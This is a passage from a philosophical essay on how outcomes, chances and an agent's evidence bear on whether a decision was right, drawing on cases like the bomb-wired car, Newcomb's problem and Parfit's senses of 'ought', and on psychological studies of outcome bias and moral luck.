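Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, describes a similar case. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin that pays $100 if you correctly bet on heads and $50 if you correctly bet on tails. Going by the chances, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails is worth $25. Satan then truthfully tells you that on about 99% of the occasions when you bet, the coin lands tails. If you take this into account, a bet on heads is worth $1 and a bet on tails is worth $49.50.

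Lewis thought it would be an "obvious blunder" to keep a credence of 1/2 in heads after getting evidence like this. But he was less sure what people with such evidence should do. He wrote in 1981 that he had "no firm views" about agents who think they can foresee the results of chance processes, and in a letter the following year he called it completely unclear what conduct would be rational for them. Price thinks that if your credences should follow the tip, your bet should too. He is surely right, since it would be strange to be almost certain of tails and still bet on heads to win more money.

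Ned Hall would describe the case differently because, as Price explains, he thinks of chance as an expert at judging what the evidence supports. If a forecast really is a reliable sign that the driver will survive, then her chance of surviving, given the forecast, is high. The chance view would then also imply that she should turn the key. The drawback is that chance no longer depends only on things like the battery, the bomb and the laws of physics, and anyone who thinks chance depends only on these can reject Hall's account. But Hall and Lewis agree about how confident the driver should be, and disagree only about whether her chance of surviving is high.

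If Lewis's description is correct, a high chance of a good result isn't worth having for its own sake. The driver who trusts the forecast should choose an act with a very low chance of success, because she has better evidence that it will succeed. People normally have good reason to care about chances only because they have no better evidence. In a world without seers, this makes no difference to the chance view's verdicts, but it does weaken the defence that surviving was never one of the driver's options, since that would be a poor reason for her to stay at home after hearing the forecast.

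### Chance as a direct guide to choice

Lewis thought that chances guide choices through credences. If you think a lottery ticket has a greater chance of winning, you should be more confident that it will win, and so it should be worth more to you. Bradley, in *Chance as a Guide to Life*, argues that chance and choice are also directly connected, by a principle he calls "Choice from Chance". If two acts have the same two possible outcomes, one better than the other, and you know the chances, you should choose the act with the higher chance of the better outcome. For example, suppose a driver can take a red car or a blue car, and each will either get her to hospital or kill her. If the red car has a 70% chance of getting her there and the blue car has a 60% chance, she should take the red one.

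Bradley proves that if people should maximize expected value, Choice from Chance implies that known chances should determine credences. Suppose two bets have the same prize, but one is on *E* and the other is on *F*. Choice from Chance requires you to prefer the bet on the event with the higher chance, and maximizing expected value requires you to prefer the bet on the event you think more likely. You can do both only if your credences rank events in the same order as their chances. If there are enough events to compare, only credences equal to the chances will do this.

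The reverse doesn't hold, because someone's credences can match the chances perfectly without settling whether she should choose acts that are merely a sign of good results or only acts that help to produce them. Bradley concludes that Lewis was wrong to think the Principal Principle captures everything we know about chance.

His argument for Choice from Chance has three premises. The first is that if the facts settle only what chance of the good outcome each act would give you, you should rank the acts by how desirable it is to have those chances. The second is that if the chance of an outcome given an act is 70%, then performing the act makes the outcome's chance 70%. The third is that a higher chance of a good outcome is better than a lower one.

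The third premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't show that chance has any value of its own. A higher chance of reaching hospital may be better only because it should make the driver more confident of getting there, which is Lewis's explanation. Bradley accepts that his proofs don't settle which principle explains the other.

He also discusses a counterexample from Arif Ahmed that resembles the driver's forecast. Armour improves a soldier's chances of surviving a battle, but an infallible oracle tells him that he will either survive without armour or die wearing it. Bradley replies, much as Hall would, that if the soldier is certain he would die in armour, he should think his chance of surviving in it is zero. Bradley adds that it is rational to follow the chances only if they are "at least as well-informed as we are". But if so, we should follow them because of the information they contain.

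Choice from Chance gives the chance view little support, because Bradley applies it to chances the agent knows, and in those cases the chance view and the subjective-probability view agree. He says in passing that he thinks it also holds for the actual chances, whether or not the agent knows them, but he doesn't argue for this.

By itself, the principle doesn't imply that turning the key of a wired car is a mistake, because turning the key and staying at home have different possible outcomes. Bradley extends it to such cases by deriving a principle called stochastic dominance, according to which one act is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value and a higher chance of reaching at least one. But neither act dominates the other here, because turning the key gives the driver a higher chance of an outcome worth 100, while staying gives her a higher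 chance of one worth at least 60. Showing that she should stay therefore requires something like expected value.

### From actual value to rational choice

Spencer (2019), in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*, starts from actual results instead of chances. He accepts the outcome view of which acts are objectively permissible, then asks what makes an act *rationally* permissible for someone who doesn't know how her options would turn out. He answers that consequentialists should compare ways of choosing by the value they can be expected to produce, and that the agent should use the best one that can guide her.

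The driver who knows that one of her two cars is wired would get almost 100 by choosing the act with the best actual result, but she can't be guided by that standard because she doesn't know which one is wired. A rule that picked the red car would score 50, the average result by her credences. Maximizing expected value would have her stay at home and score 60. Spencer argues that no rule that depends only on the agent's credences and values can score higher than maximizing expected value. Such a rule's score is the expected value of the act it selects, or the average of those values if it selects several acts, and this can't exceed the highest expected value available.

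If this works, someone can accept Moore's criterion and still explain why the driver should do something she knows isn't objectively right. But Spencer scores the rules by averaging their results according to the agent's credences, which comes close to assuming that expected value is what matters. Someone who scored them by their worst possible results would get a more cautious rule. Spencer acknowledges that there are many other ways to score the rules, but defends his as simple and points out that it never scores any rule higher than the rule of choosing the act with the best actual result.

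The derivation also assumes that there is a fact about how each option would have turned out. In a footnote to *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells suggest that if there are no such facts about unchosen acts, one could replace an act's actual value with the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their chances, which is how the chance view measures objective value. They aren't sure that this average could serve the same purpose in their theory. But the step that favours expected value would still hold as long as the agent has no evidence that bypasses chance, because the averaging formula then makes an act's expected value equal to her estimate of its chance-weighted value.

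Spencer doesn't think people should always maximize expected value. In one of his examples, an agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate her has already filled the boxes. If he predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other, and if he predicted that she would take the envelope, he put $50 in each. The boxes contain $100 between them, so by her present credences at least one has an expected value of $50 or more, which is better than the envelope. But if she decides to take that box, she has strong evidence that it is empty. Spencer thinks a reason that disappears when she acts on it can't guide her, and that she should take the envelope. He considers such cases rare enough to call expected value theory "nearly true".

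People can also fail to maximize expected value because they have lost track of it. Spencer and Wells imagine a firefighter who calculates the expected value of entering a burning building through each of its three doors, then loses her notes. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the others scored 0 and 10, but not which was which, and she has no time to recalculate. They think she should use the middle door, although she knows that one of the others has a higher expected value by her own credences. Like Mason's exhausted doctor, she can't use the standard that would be best for someone thinking more clearly.

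### When the agent knows which act is better

The averaging formula also assumes that the agent's choice gives her no evidence about the chances. That assumption fails in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take both boxes or only the opaque one. Yesterday a predictor who is right about 99% of the time predicted your choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if he predicted that you would take both.

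Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by your credence in it given that you perform the act. Taking only the opaque box is then worth

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000,

and taking both is worth

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

According to causal decision theory, this treats a sign of the million as though it were a way of getting it. Your choice can't affect what is already in the box, so you should use the same credence that the million is there whichever act you are considering. Taking both boxes is then worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever that credence is. The usual formula for expected value uses the probability of an outcome "given the act", so read literally it is the evidential formula. The two theories agree about the driver, because turning the key is no evidence that somebody has wired the car.

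On the outcome view, taking both boxes is right because it gets you $1,000 more than taking one. The chance view agrees, because whether the money is there is already settled when you choose. You can work this out without knowing what is in the opaque box. In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, Schwarz asks us to imagine that the sums are amounts of moral value and that the agent wants exactly what morality values. She knows that she objectively ought to take both boxes, but evidential decision theory implies that doing so would be irrational.

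This is harder to accept than the verdict about the driver with one sound car and one wired car. The driver also chooses an act that she knows isn't the best, but her excuse is that she doesn't know which car to take, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem knows which act is better.

Ahmed and Spencer (2019) build a general argument from this kind of conflict in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*. They claim that if options have objective values, it should always be rationally permissible to choose an option you are certain has the highest one. They show that evidential decision theory sometimes forbids this, so if that theory is true, options don't have objective values.

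Ahmed and Spencer don't think that Newcomb's problem is enough to establish this, because an evidential decision theorist might deny that taking both boxes has the higher objective value. Price, for example, proposes that one thing depends causally on another just when a deciding agent should treat it as evidentially dependent on the other. On his account, choosing only the opaque box does affect whether the million is there. Ahmed and Spencer's successful argument relies on the more general claim that objective value is always "Newcombizable". Roughly, whatever objective value is, there could be a choice like Newcomb's in which the agent is certain which option has more of it but, according to evidential decision theory, she should choose another.

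Ahmed and Spencer disagree about whether to give up objective values or evidential decision theory. Ahmed is presumably the one inclined to reject objective values, since he has written an influential defence of evidential decision theory and Spencer rejects that theory in his own paper. Their result matters to anyone who combines the subjective-probability view with an objective standard, as Oddie and Menzies do. If the agent's expected value is supposed to be her best estimate of how well an act meets that standard, she should calculate it causally.

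## Are these rival answers or answers to different questions?

A philosopher who keeps an objective standard alongside a subjective one, as Oddie and Menzies do, has to explain how the two fit together. A popular answer is that they don't compete, because "right" and "ought" have more than one sense. The driver in the hidden bomb case would then act as she ought in one sense but not in another, and the outcome view and the subjective-probability view could both be true.

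### Right decisions and rational ones

J. J. C. Smart (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, recommended using "right" for the act that in fact produces the best results, and "rational" for the act likely to do so on the evidence available to the agent. Suppose that in 1938 somebody near Berchtesgaden jumped into a river to save a drowning man, who turned out to be Hitler. Smart said the rescuer did the wrong thing, but from a motive so useful in general that we should praise him and perhaps even give him a medal.

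Smart first said that it is rational to try to do what is right. Jill's three drugs show the problem with this, since trying to give the best drug would mean gambling on B or C. Smart saw the difficulty and added that a more accurate formula would weight the goodness of results by their probabilities. With that correction, "right" in his sense fits the outcome view, and "rational" is close to the evidence version of the subjective-probability view. His "rational" is slightly stricter, because he also calls an act irrational if the agent reasoned badly and only happened to choose what the evidence supported.

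Peterson, in *An Introduction to Decision Theory*, draws the same distinction with the battle of Narva. In November 1700 King Carl of Sweden and 8,000 troops attacked a Russian army about ten times as large. They were almost certain to lose and had little to gain, but a blizzard blinded the Russians, and the Swedes won in under two hours. Peterson calls the decision to attack irrational but right, and he would have to say the same about turning the key in the known bomb case. He admits that even after a decision we may be unable to know what would have happened otherwise, so we may never find out which decisions were right in this sense.

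Smart presented his proposal as a recommendation about how to use words. Moore and Jackson could both adopt it and still disagree about what Jill ought to do, because it doesn't tie "ought" to either "right" or "rational".

### Parfit's senses, and a place for chances

Derek Parfit applied the idea to "wrong" and "ought" themselves. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* sets out his definitions. An act is wrong

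- in the fact-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if the agent knew all the morally relevant facts;
- in the evidence-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if she believed what the available evidence gives her decisive reasons to believe, and those beliefs were true;
- in the belief-relative sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense if her actual beliefs about those facts were true.

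If we apply the same definitions to prudence, turning the key in the hidden bomb case is wrong only in the fact-relative sense. Parfit thought people who ignore these distinctions may "needlessly disagree".

The magazine article considers whether "wrong" might have only one sense, so that we can ask whether an act was wrong given all the facts, or given only what the agent knew. It concludes that "given only" makes no sense. Whether a promise binds someone depends on whether she made it under duress, so there is no answer to what she ought to do given only that she promised. This seems too pessimistic, at least for people who judge acts by expected value. Someone who knows only that a woman made a promise can still estimate the probability that she made it under duress. "Given only what she knew" can mean that we weigh everything she didn't know by its probability.

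None of these schemes has an obvious place for the chance view. Smart said that utilitarianism needed a theory of objective probability, but he suggested defining it as the subjective probability of an unbiased and far-sighted person, which is closer to evidence than to chance. Parfit's fact-relative sense is ambiguous in the lucky ignition case. Turning the key was right, as on the outcome view, if "all the facts" include where the electrons were about to go, but wrong, as on the chance view, if they include only what was settled when the driver chose. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, suggest thinking of the objective "ought" as what an omniscient being would advise. But where the future is open, even such an adviser may know only the chances.

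Wedgwood, in *Decision-Theoretic Virtue Ethics*, uses chances to fill this gap. In an example adapted from Douglas Portmore, Ka'eo is playing darts when a demon makes him an offer. If he stops playing, nothing happens. If he throws and hits the bullseye, 10,000 people each get a small reward, but if he misses, the demon kills an innocent person. Ka'eo stops. Suppose there is no fact about whether he would have hit the bullseye. Wedgwood thinks that throwing was objectively permissible if the chance of success was extremely high, but not if it was low. He is not a consequentialist, but he says that consequentialists can use a formula based on the chances to determine what is objectively permissible.

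This makes the chance view a rival to the outcome view as an account of the objective sense. If Ka'eo had thrown against long odds and hit the bullseye, the throw would still be objectively impermissible under Wedgwood's formula. Anyone who also wants a sense in which the throw was right needs to add one that depends on actual results.

### A shout from the car park

Suppose the driver has concluded, "I ought to turn the key," and a passer-by who has seen the bomb shouts, "No, you ought not to turn it!" If she means "ought" in the evidence-relative sense and he means it in the fact-relative sense, both statements are true, and it is hard to see why he said "No". Someone who says a girl is tall for her age does not disagree with someone who says she is short for a basketball player. It would also be odd for the driver to look under the bonnet and admit that she had been wrong, since what she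 said was true in the sense she meant.

Judith Jarvis Thomson used cases like this to argue for a single, objective "ought". The passer-by's words seem true, although the driver has no evidence of the danger. On Thomson's account, the two were talking about the same thing and the driver was mistaken. That is a natural description of the hidden bomb case, because the driver expected turning the key to have the best outcome. It doesn't fit a driver who knows that one of her two cars is wired to a bomb, but not which, and concludes, "I ought to stay at home." A passer-by who knows which car is safe can say, "No, you ought to take the red one." But she can't have meant that staying would have the best outcome, because she knew that one of the cars would get her to hospital.

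*"Ought" and the Perspective of the Agent* (Kiesewetter 2011) reports that Thomson later modified her position and by 2008 held, roughly, that what someone ought to do depends only on facts that are or could be available to a human being. This limit would let the bomb count but exclude the future path of the electrons. Kiesewetter objects that a doctor in Jill's position might know that someone knows which drug is the cure. If the doctor accepted Thomson's later view, she would have to conclude that she ought not to give drug A.

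David McCarthy argues in *Actions, beliefs, and consequences* (1998) that the bystander's warning can be true even if what an agent ought to do depends on her own evidence. Kiesewetter defends this claim by holding that what someone ought to do at a given moment depends on the evidence available to her at that moment, not on the evidence available when somebody judges what she ought to do. If the driver turns the key, she will do so a few seconds after the shout, and by then the shout will have given her evidence of a bomb. So the bystander's words are true as he shouts them, partly because his shout provides that evidence. This improves on Prichard's account, on which they start out false.

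But suppose the passer-by is behind thick glass, where the driver can't hear him, and he mutters, "She ought not to turn that key." On Kiesewetter's account, this is false unless he is using some special sense of "ought". Kiesewetter defends the corresponding verdict about Jill, which is plausible, since someone who knows that drug C is the cure but can't reach her should agree that she ought to play safe. The verdict is much less plausible about the driver, because the man behind the glass seems to mean exactly what he would have shouted if she could hear him.

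The account has a bigger problem if the man who planted the bomb walks up and says, "You ought to turn the key." On this account, what he says is true as long as he keeps quiet about the bomb. Kiesewetter discusses a bystander who withholds his knowledge from Jill. He replies that the bystander's remark would be misleading but not false, because it would suggest that he was relying on the best information he could share. But most people would probably call the bomber's remark a lie.

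### Three speakers and four envelopes

Two senses of "ought" are too few, because advisers often know more than the agent without knowing everything. In *Rationality in Retrospect*, Schroeder (2022) imagines that Xiao may keep the contents of one of four envelopes. She knows that the first contains $4,000 and that the others contain $5,000, $6,000 and nothing, in some order. Ying also knows that the $5,000 is in the second envelope. Zach knows everything Ying knows, and also that the $6,000 is in the third.

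| Speaker | First envelope | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao | $4,000 | $3,667 | $3,667 | $3,667 |
| Ying | $4,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Zach | $4,000 | $5,000 | $6,000 | $0 |

*Expected value of each envelope on each speaker's information.*

Xiao will say that she ought to take the first envelope, Ying will say the second, and Zach will say the third. Ying can't mean that the second is best on Xiao's information, because he knows that it isn't. He can't mean that it is best given all the facts either, because he knows that some other envelope contains $6,000.

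In *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* (2010), Björnsson and Finlay allow for speakers like Ying by treating a sentence with "ought" as incomplete until the context supplies a body of information and a standard or goal. On this view, Parfit's fact-relative sense is the limiting case in which the information includes every truth. Xiao's sentence is about what is best on her information and Ying's is about what is best on his, so both can be true.

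Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane object that this disconnects advice from deliberation. If Xiao wants to know what she ought to do on her own information, she has already found the correct answer, and Ying can't help her with it. Björnsson and Finlay reply that people who deliberate care mainly about what is at stake, and only derivatively about which "ought" sentences are true.

They support this with a version of the miners case. The agent plans to leave both shafts open, which will save nine of the ten miners. On his information, this is clearly what he ought to do. A physicist knows where the miners are, but her information is complicated. If she explains it, he has a 99% chance of understanding it and saving all ten, and a 1% chance of getting confused and saving nine. Speaking up makes him slightly less likely to be right about what he ought to do. She plainly should speak up anyway,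 because what matters to both of them is saving the miners.

The passer-by's "No" still needs explaining. Björnsson and Finlay point out that people often respond to something other than the literal meaning of a sentence. If you mention that someone told you Sally stole the money, and I answer, "Yes, that's true, she did," I am agreeing that she stole it, not that someone told you so. Similarly, the passer-by's "No" rejects the driver's decision. He would more naturally shout "No, don't do that!" than "No, that's false!"

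This account explains the shout well. Kiesewetter objects that it gives up the natural idea that advisers try to answer the agent's own question, but Björnsson and Finlay can reply that people often advise someone who isn't asking anything, as with the driver, who wasn't wondering about bombs. Their account is less convincing for the man behind the glass, who can't hope to change her decision. They treat such remarks as a kind of simulated advice, which may be correct but makes the explanation rather elaborate.

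### Which "ought" has the last word?

Telling an agent that "ought" has several senses doesn't tell her what to do. A driver who knows that one of her two cars is wired to explode, but not which, may accept that she ought to take the safe one in the fact-relative sense and ought to stay at home in the evidence-relative sense. She still has to decide whether to drive or stay at home.

Kiesewetter concludes that deliberation needs an unqualified "ought". You can consistently believe that you ought to do something relative to one body of information and ought not to do it relative to another, but you can't rationally intend both to do it and not to do it. He also relies on the principle, emphasised by John Broome, that it is irrational not to intend what you believe you ought to do. If the "ought" of deliberation were the objective one, Jill would have to intend not to give drug A. So Kiesewetter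 thinks that this "ought" must depend on the agent's evidence.

According to *A Consequentialist Distinction* (2008), we ought to do what maximizes actual value, but we ought to *try* to do what maximizes expected value. Jill therefore ought to give the drug that cures, but ought to try to do something else. This compromise is consistent, but Jill still has to decide by expected value, because she can settle only what to try to do by deliberating.

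If Björnsson and Finlay are right about what people care about when they deliberate, the driver doesn't need to find a privileged "ought". She wants to live, and following the "ought" relative to the best information she can get is the best available means to that end. If she gets better information, she will switch to the "ought" relative to that information. Allan Gibbard wrote, in a line quoted in *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), that in reasoning to decisions we must think "as if" acts had properties that include a "conclusive to-be-doneness". Someone who suspects that there are no such properties can accept that deliberation has to end without accepting that a special kind of "ought" fact ends it.

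The several-senses proposal avoids committing to one official sense of "right", but it makes little difference to the choice. Anyone who cares about staying alive and has no more information to gather will choose by the probabilities she has. The objective standards matter earlier, while she can still find out which car is sound. So the proposal can explain why each standard seems correct to somebody, but the standards aren't equally useful to an agent who has to choose now. A philosopher such as Mason, who wants a single best account of rightness, can still ask which sense "right" should have.

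### After the engine starts

On a common view, rationality is the standard before a choice and correctness is the standard after it. A poker player considers the odds when deciding whether to call, then says "I should have folded" when she sees her opponent's hand. Schroeder thinks the order should be reversed, with correctness as the standard before the choice and rationality as the standard after it.

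Schroeder argues that before the bet, the player thinks about her opponent's cards, not her own beliefs. Thinking about her beliefs would only add another source of error, because people can be wrong about their own minds. Afterwards she has a reason to separate what she knew from how things were, because to decide whether she should play the same hand the same way next time, she has to ask how well she used her information. Schroeder compares this to tuning a machine. To judge that a choice was rational is to assess the agent's performance, which is why such judgements go with praise and blame, while good and bad results call for congratulation and commiseration.

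Schroeder holds that "ought" is a word for advice and deliberation, and that it always expresses the speaker's own information. He doesn't think it describes what is best relative to that information, as Björnsson and Finlay do. Roughly, to believe that Xiao ought to take an envelope is just to have credences on which that envelope has the highest expected value. Deciding what you ought to do is then the same as deciding what to do.

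Schroeder concludes that Parfit never managed to introduce a fact-relative sense. Philosophers who invent an example can stipulate everything in it, so they are in Zach's position, and what they say about the agent reflects their own complete information. This explains well why a reader who knows about the bomb finds it obvious that the driver ought not to turn the key. But the account has trouble with speakers who know less than the agent. If Xiao had secretly seen inside the third envelope, Ying would still say that she ought to take the second, and it would be odd to treat Ying's opinion as a serious rival to Xiao's. Schroeder acknowledges that such cases depend on details he leaves open.

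Suppose the driver in the lucky ignition case learns about the bomb and the tunnelling once she is safely in hospital. She can truly say that turning the key was rational, because nothing she knew counted against it. On Schroeder's account she can also say, "I ought to have turned it," since she now knows that it got her to hospital. The driver in the known bomb case could also say she ought to have turned the key, but she would have to admit that her choice was irrational and that she should never do anything like it again.

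The passer-by may still tell the driver in the lucky ignition, "You shouldn't have turned that key! It was almost certain to kill you." He knows that she survived, so he isn't expressing all of his present information, and Schroeder's account of "ought" doesn't easily explain why his remark sounds reasonable. The chance view explains it, because what he says about the chances before she turned the key is still true. He might also be drawing a lesson for the future, that nobody should start a car wired to a bomb. This is sound advice for people who know about the wiring, but it wouldn't have helped the driver that morning. She would be wrong to resolve never again to start a car that showed no sign of danger.

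## Do people judge decisions by their results, and should they?

Someone who takes a foolish risk and gets away with it may feel that the result has proved her right. The outcome view owes some of its appeal to this feeling, as well as to Moore's arguments and the way people give advice. Psychologists have measured how strongly results affect people's judgements, and their findings bear on whether this feeling is evidence about what makes an act right.

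### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, described a 55-year-old man whose heart condition has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His doctor goes ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in another the man dies. Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania were told to judge the quality of the thinking behind this and other medical decisions, and rated each from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). On average they gave the doctor 0.85 when the patient lived and -0.05 when he died.

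The experimenters asked eight of the students afterwards whether results ought to count. Seven said no, but their ratings had still favoured the successes. Four of the eight wrongly thought they had ignored the results.

The students might have suspected that the doctor knew more than the story mentioned. To rule this out in another experiment, 40 participants judged bets settled by a fair roulette wheel and were told that the person betting knew no more than they did. In one case, a man chooses between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from -30 to 30, participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and -6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on how a gamble he declined would have turned out, which matters on the outcome view too. When he took the $200, they rated his choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost and 9.3 if it would have won.

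In a further experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that a red card would win each of them $20. Half the cards in one deck were red, and the proportion in the other was unknown. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck first and then switched to the other. Switching made sense after a black card, which suggested that the unknown deck had few red cards, but not after a red one. Yet when both draws won, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. When both draws lost, three became more willing and 12 became less willing, even though switching was the better choice in that case.

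Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass story with 692 people online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023). Each person read only one version and had to answer a question about the 8% death rate correctly before going on. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. When the patient made the decision himself, the scores were 1.76 and 0.90. Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 1.10 for the doctor and 0.77 for the patient. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

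Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants said that one should take the outcome into account. Only 44 said otherwise, and they too rated the successes higher. So it isn't clear that most people in the replication were breaking a rule they accepted, although some may have thought the question was about the outcomes the patient could expect. Neither study told the story without a result, so we can't tell from them whether success raises people's opinion of a risk or failure lowers it.

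Experienced people show the effect too. In June 2023, supervisors of trainee family doctors at Erasmus Medical Center scored diagnostic decisions out of 10, where 5 or less meant insufficient. According to *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, the 62 supervisors gave an average of 6.26 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly. But the diagnoses were ambiguous, so a bad result might have been some evidence that the trainee had missed something.

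### When a result is evidence about the odds

Judging a decision by its result is often sensible. Baron and Hershey accept that if we know only that a decision ended in disaster, we may reasonably suspect it was a bad one.

Take the earlier values of 60 for staying at home, 100 for reaching hospital and 0 for death, and suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that the wounded driver's car has a 90% chance of getting her there and that it has a 50% chance. Before she leaves, he estimates her chance at 70%, so driving looks like the better bet. If she arrives, the probability that she had the better kind of car rises to

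0.9 / (0.9 + 0.5) ≈ 0.64,

and his estimate of the chance she had when she set off rises to about 76%. If she dies, the probability that she had the better kind of car falls to

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 0.17,

and his estimate falls to about 57%. Driving is the better bet only if the chance is above 60%. So an observer who accepts the chance view can reasonably conclude that she chose well if she lives and badly if she dies, because he has learned something about her car. On the subjective-probability view, the result matters only if it is a sign of what she knew or had reason to believe.

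This inference fails when the odds are already known. If the observer is sure that the car had a 70% chance, his estimate stays at 70% whatever happens. In the lucky ignition case, the driver's chance of surviving is one in a trillion by stipulation, so her survival can't show that turning the key was safer.

Such a figure is hard to take seriously, though, because anyone who started a car wired to a bomb in real life and survived would conclude that the bomb was faulty. If even one bomb in a million is a dud, a survivor is about a million times more likely to have had a dud than to have been saved by tunnelling electrons. Readers who feel that the driver's survival counts in favour of turning the key may be reasoning as they sensibly would about a real car. Baron and Hershey similarly worry that some participants in their own experiments may not have believed the stories' descriptions of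 the information the decision-makers had.

Treating luck as evidence can also lead people to make worse decisions. One example in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* is that people whose homes escape a natural disaster by chance are less inclined to take precautions afterwards than neighbours whose homes were damaged.

### Luck in results

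Some philosophers think results matter morally even when they aren't evidence about the odds. Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel gave the question its modern form in 1976, under the name "moral luck". Nagel noted that most people think a person is responsible only for what is under her control, yet seem to judge people by results that nobody controls. A parent who carelessly leaves a baby in a bath with the water running has done something terrible if the baby drowns, but has only been careless if it doesn't.

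Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who leaves his family to work in the South Seas. The painter can't know beforehand whether he will produce great art, and Williams thought that only success could justify his choice. This is close to the feeling that success vindicates a risk, but Williams also thought that the source of a failure matters. Discovering that he had no talent would show that the painter had been wrong to go, but a career-ending injury on the journey would not. The unlucky ignition resembles the injury, because the explosion has nothing to do with the driver's plan. If an outside accident can't show that this driver was wrong to turn the key, it is hard to see how one could show that the driver in the known bomb case was right to.

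Legal punishment depends partly on results. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, notes that in Massachusetts a drunk driver who hit a tree could expect a $250 fine, while one who killed a girl faced at least two and a half years in prison. He wanted to know whether people think the second driver acts more wrongly or only deserves more punishment. Volunteers on a website, 160 for each question, read stories such as one about Jenny, who is welding a piece of metal held by her partner. Versions of the story differed in whether she wanted to burn her partner's hand, whether she thought the heat would burn it, and whether the partner was burned or happened to let go in time.

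| Question | Agent's belief | Agent's desire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

*Share of the variation in ratings that each factor explained.*

Judgements of wrongness hardly depended on the result, but blame and punishment depended on it a good deal. In *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgement, Kupfer et al. (2026) still cite the finding about wrongness, and add that people may also infer from a result what the agent had in mind.

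In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery tested the intuition behind Nagel's bath example. Two mothers, Anna and Beth, each leave a two-year-old son standing beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. Anna comes back to find her son drowned, and Beth finds hers standing where she left him. In the study, 196 people each read about only one mother, and another 95 read about both.

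| Judgement | *d*, one mother | *d*, both mothers | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

*Effect of the result on ratings of the mothers.*

A follow-up with 566 people, who each read about one mother, suggests why the result matters more when people see a single case. Those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for the others, and they agreed more strongly that the mother should have realised the danger. The two groups didn't differ significantly in what they thought she knew or believed. Kneer and Machery attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely something was once it has happened.

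They acknowledge that it could instead be a reasonable inference about the odds, like the observer's inference about the car. They prefer the first explanation partly because most people who see both cases treat the mothers alike. That isn't decisive, since people may repeat a rating just to be consistent, as many of Baron and Hershey's students said they had done. But Kneer and Machery also asked 320 people about the general principle, and 81% agreed that two people who do the same thing in the same frame of mind act equally wrongly, even if chance alone makes one result worse. Only 64% thought that they deserve equal punishment.

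Hindsight can't be the whole explanation, though. In one experiment from Kneer and Skoczeń's *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, a farmer decides not to put up flood barriers around her workers' lodgings, and an expert witness tells a court that there was a 5% chance of a flood. When participants were given that figure, the result no longer significantly affected how likely they thought the flood had been or how negligent they thought the farmer was. But it still affected blame (*d* = 0.38) and punishment (*d* = 0.63). More than half of the 169 participants still put the probability above 5%, so stating the odds doesn't guarantee that people will use them. Kneer and Skoczeń didn't ask participants whether the farmer's decision was wrong.

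People may have good reasons to punish by results even if they don't think results make an act more wrong. Baron and Hershey point out that it is usually hard to find out what someone knew, so the severity of the harm gives a clue to how careless she was. They add that a rule of punishing by severity may set a clearer precedent.

### Judging the driver and judging the act

Judging whether an act was right means comparing it with the agent's other options, while judging whether she deserves praise or blame means asking what her choice shows about her and what other people can fairly hold against her. As Moore insisted, the two judgments can differ. Some intuitions about the car cases seem to conflict only because some are about the act and others are about the agent.

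In the hidden bomb case, it is natural to say both that the driver mustn't turn the key and, afterwards, that she couldn't have known. These remarks are consistent because the first is about the act and the second is about her. The driver in the unlucky ignition couldn't have known either, but few people would say that she mustn't turn the key of a sound car. Only the car differs between these cases, so neither blame nor the result can explain why people judge them differently. This pair of cases supports the chance view.

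In the lucky ignition, the driver deserves no blame for turning the key and no credit for surviving. People might be delighted that she turned it, but they would be reacting to the result, and they could be just as delighted if the bomb had fallen off the car by itself. In the known bomb case, most people would call the driver a reckless fool. A defender of the outcome view can agree, as long as they are criticising her rather than what she did. The case counts against the outcome view only if people also think that she ought to have left the key alone. They probably do, and the fact that they blame her doesn't explain that judgement away.

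Results can affect judgements about a person more than judgements about what she could have done. *Investigators are human too* reports that when a patient-safety incident had a worse outcome, people held the staff more responsible but didn't consider the incident more avoidable.

### What the ratings can settle

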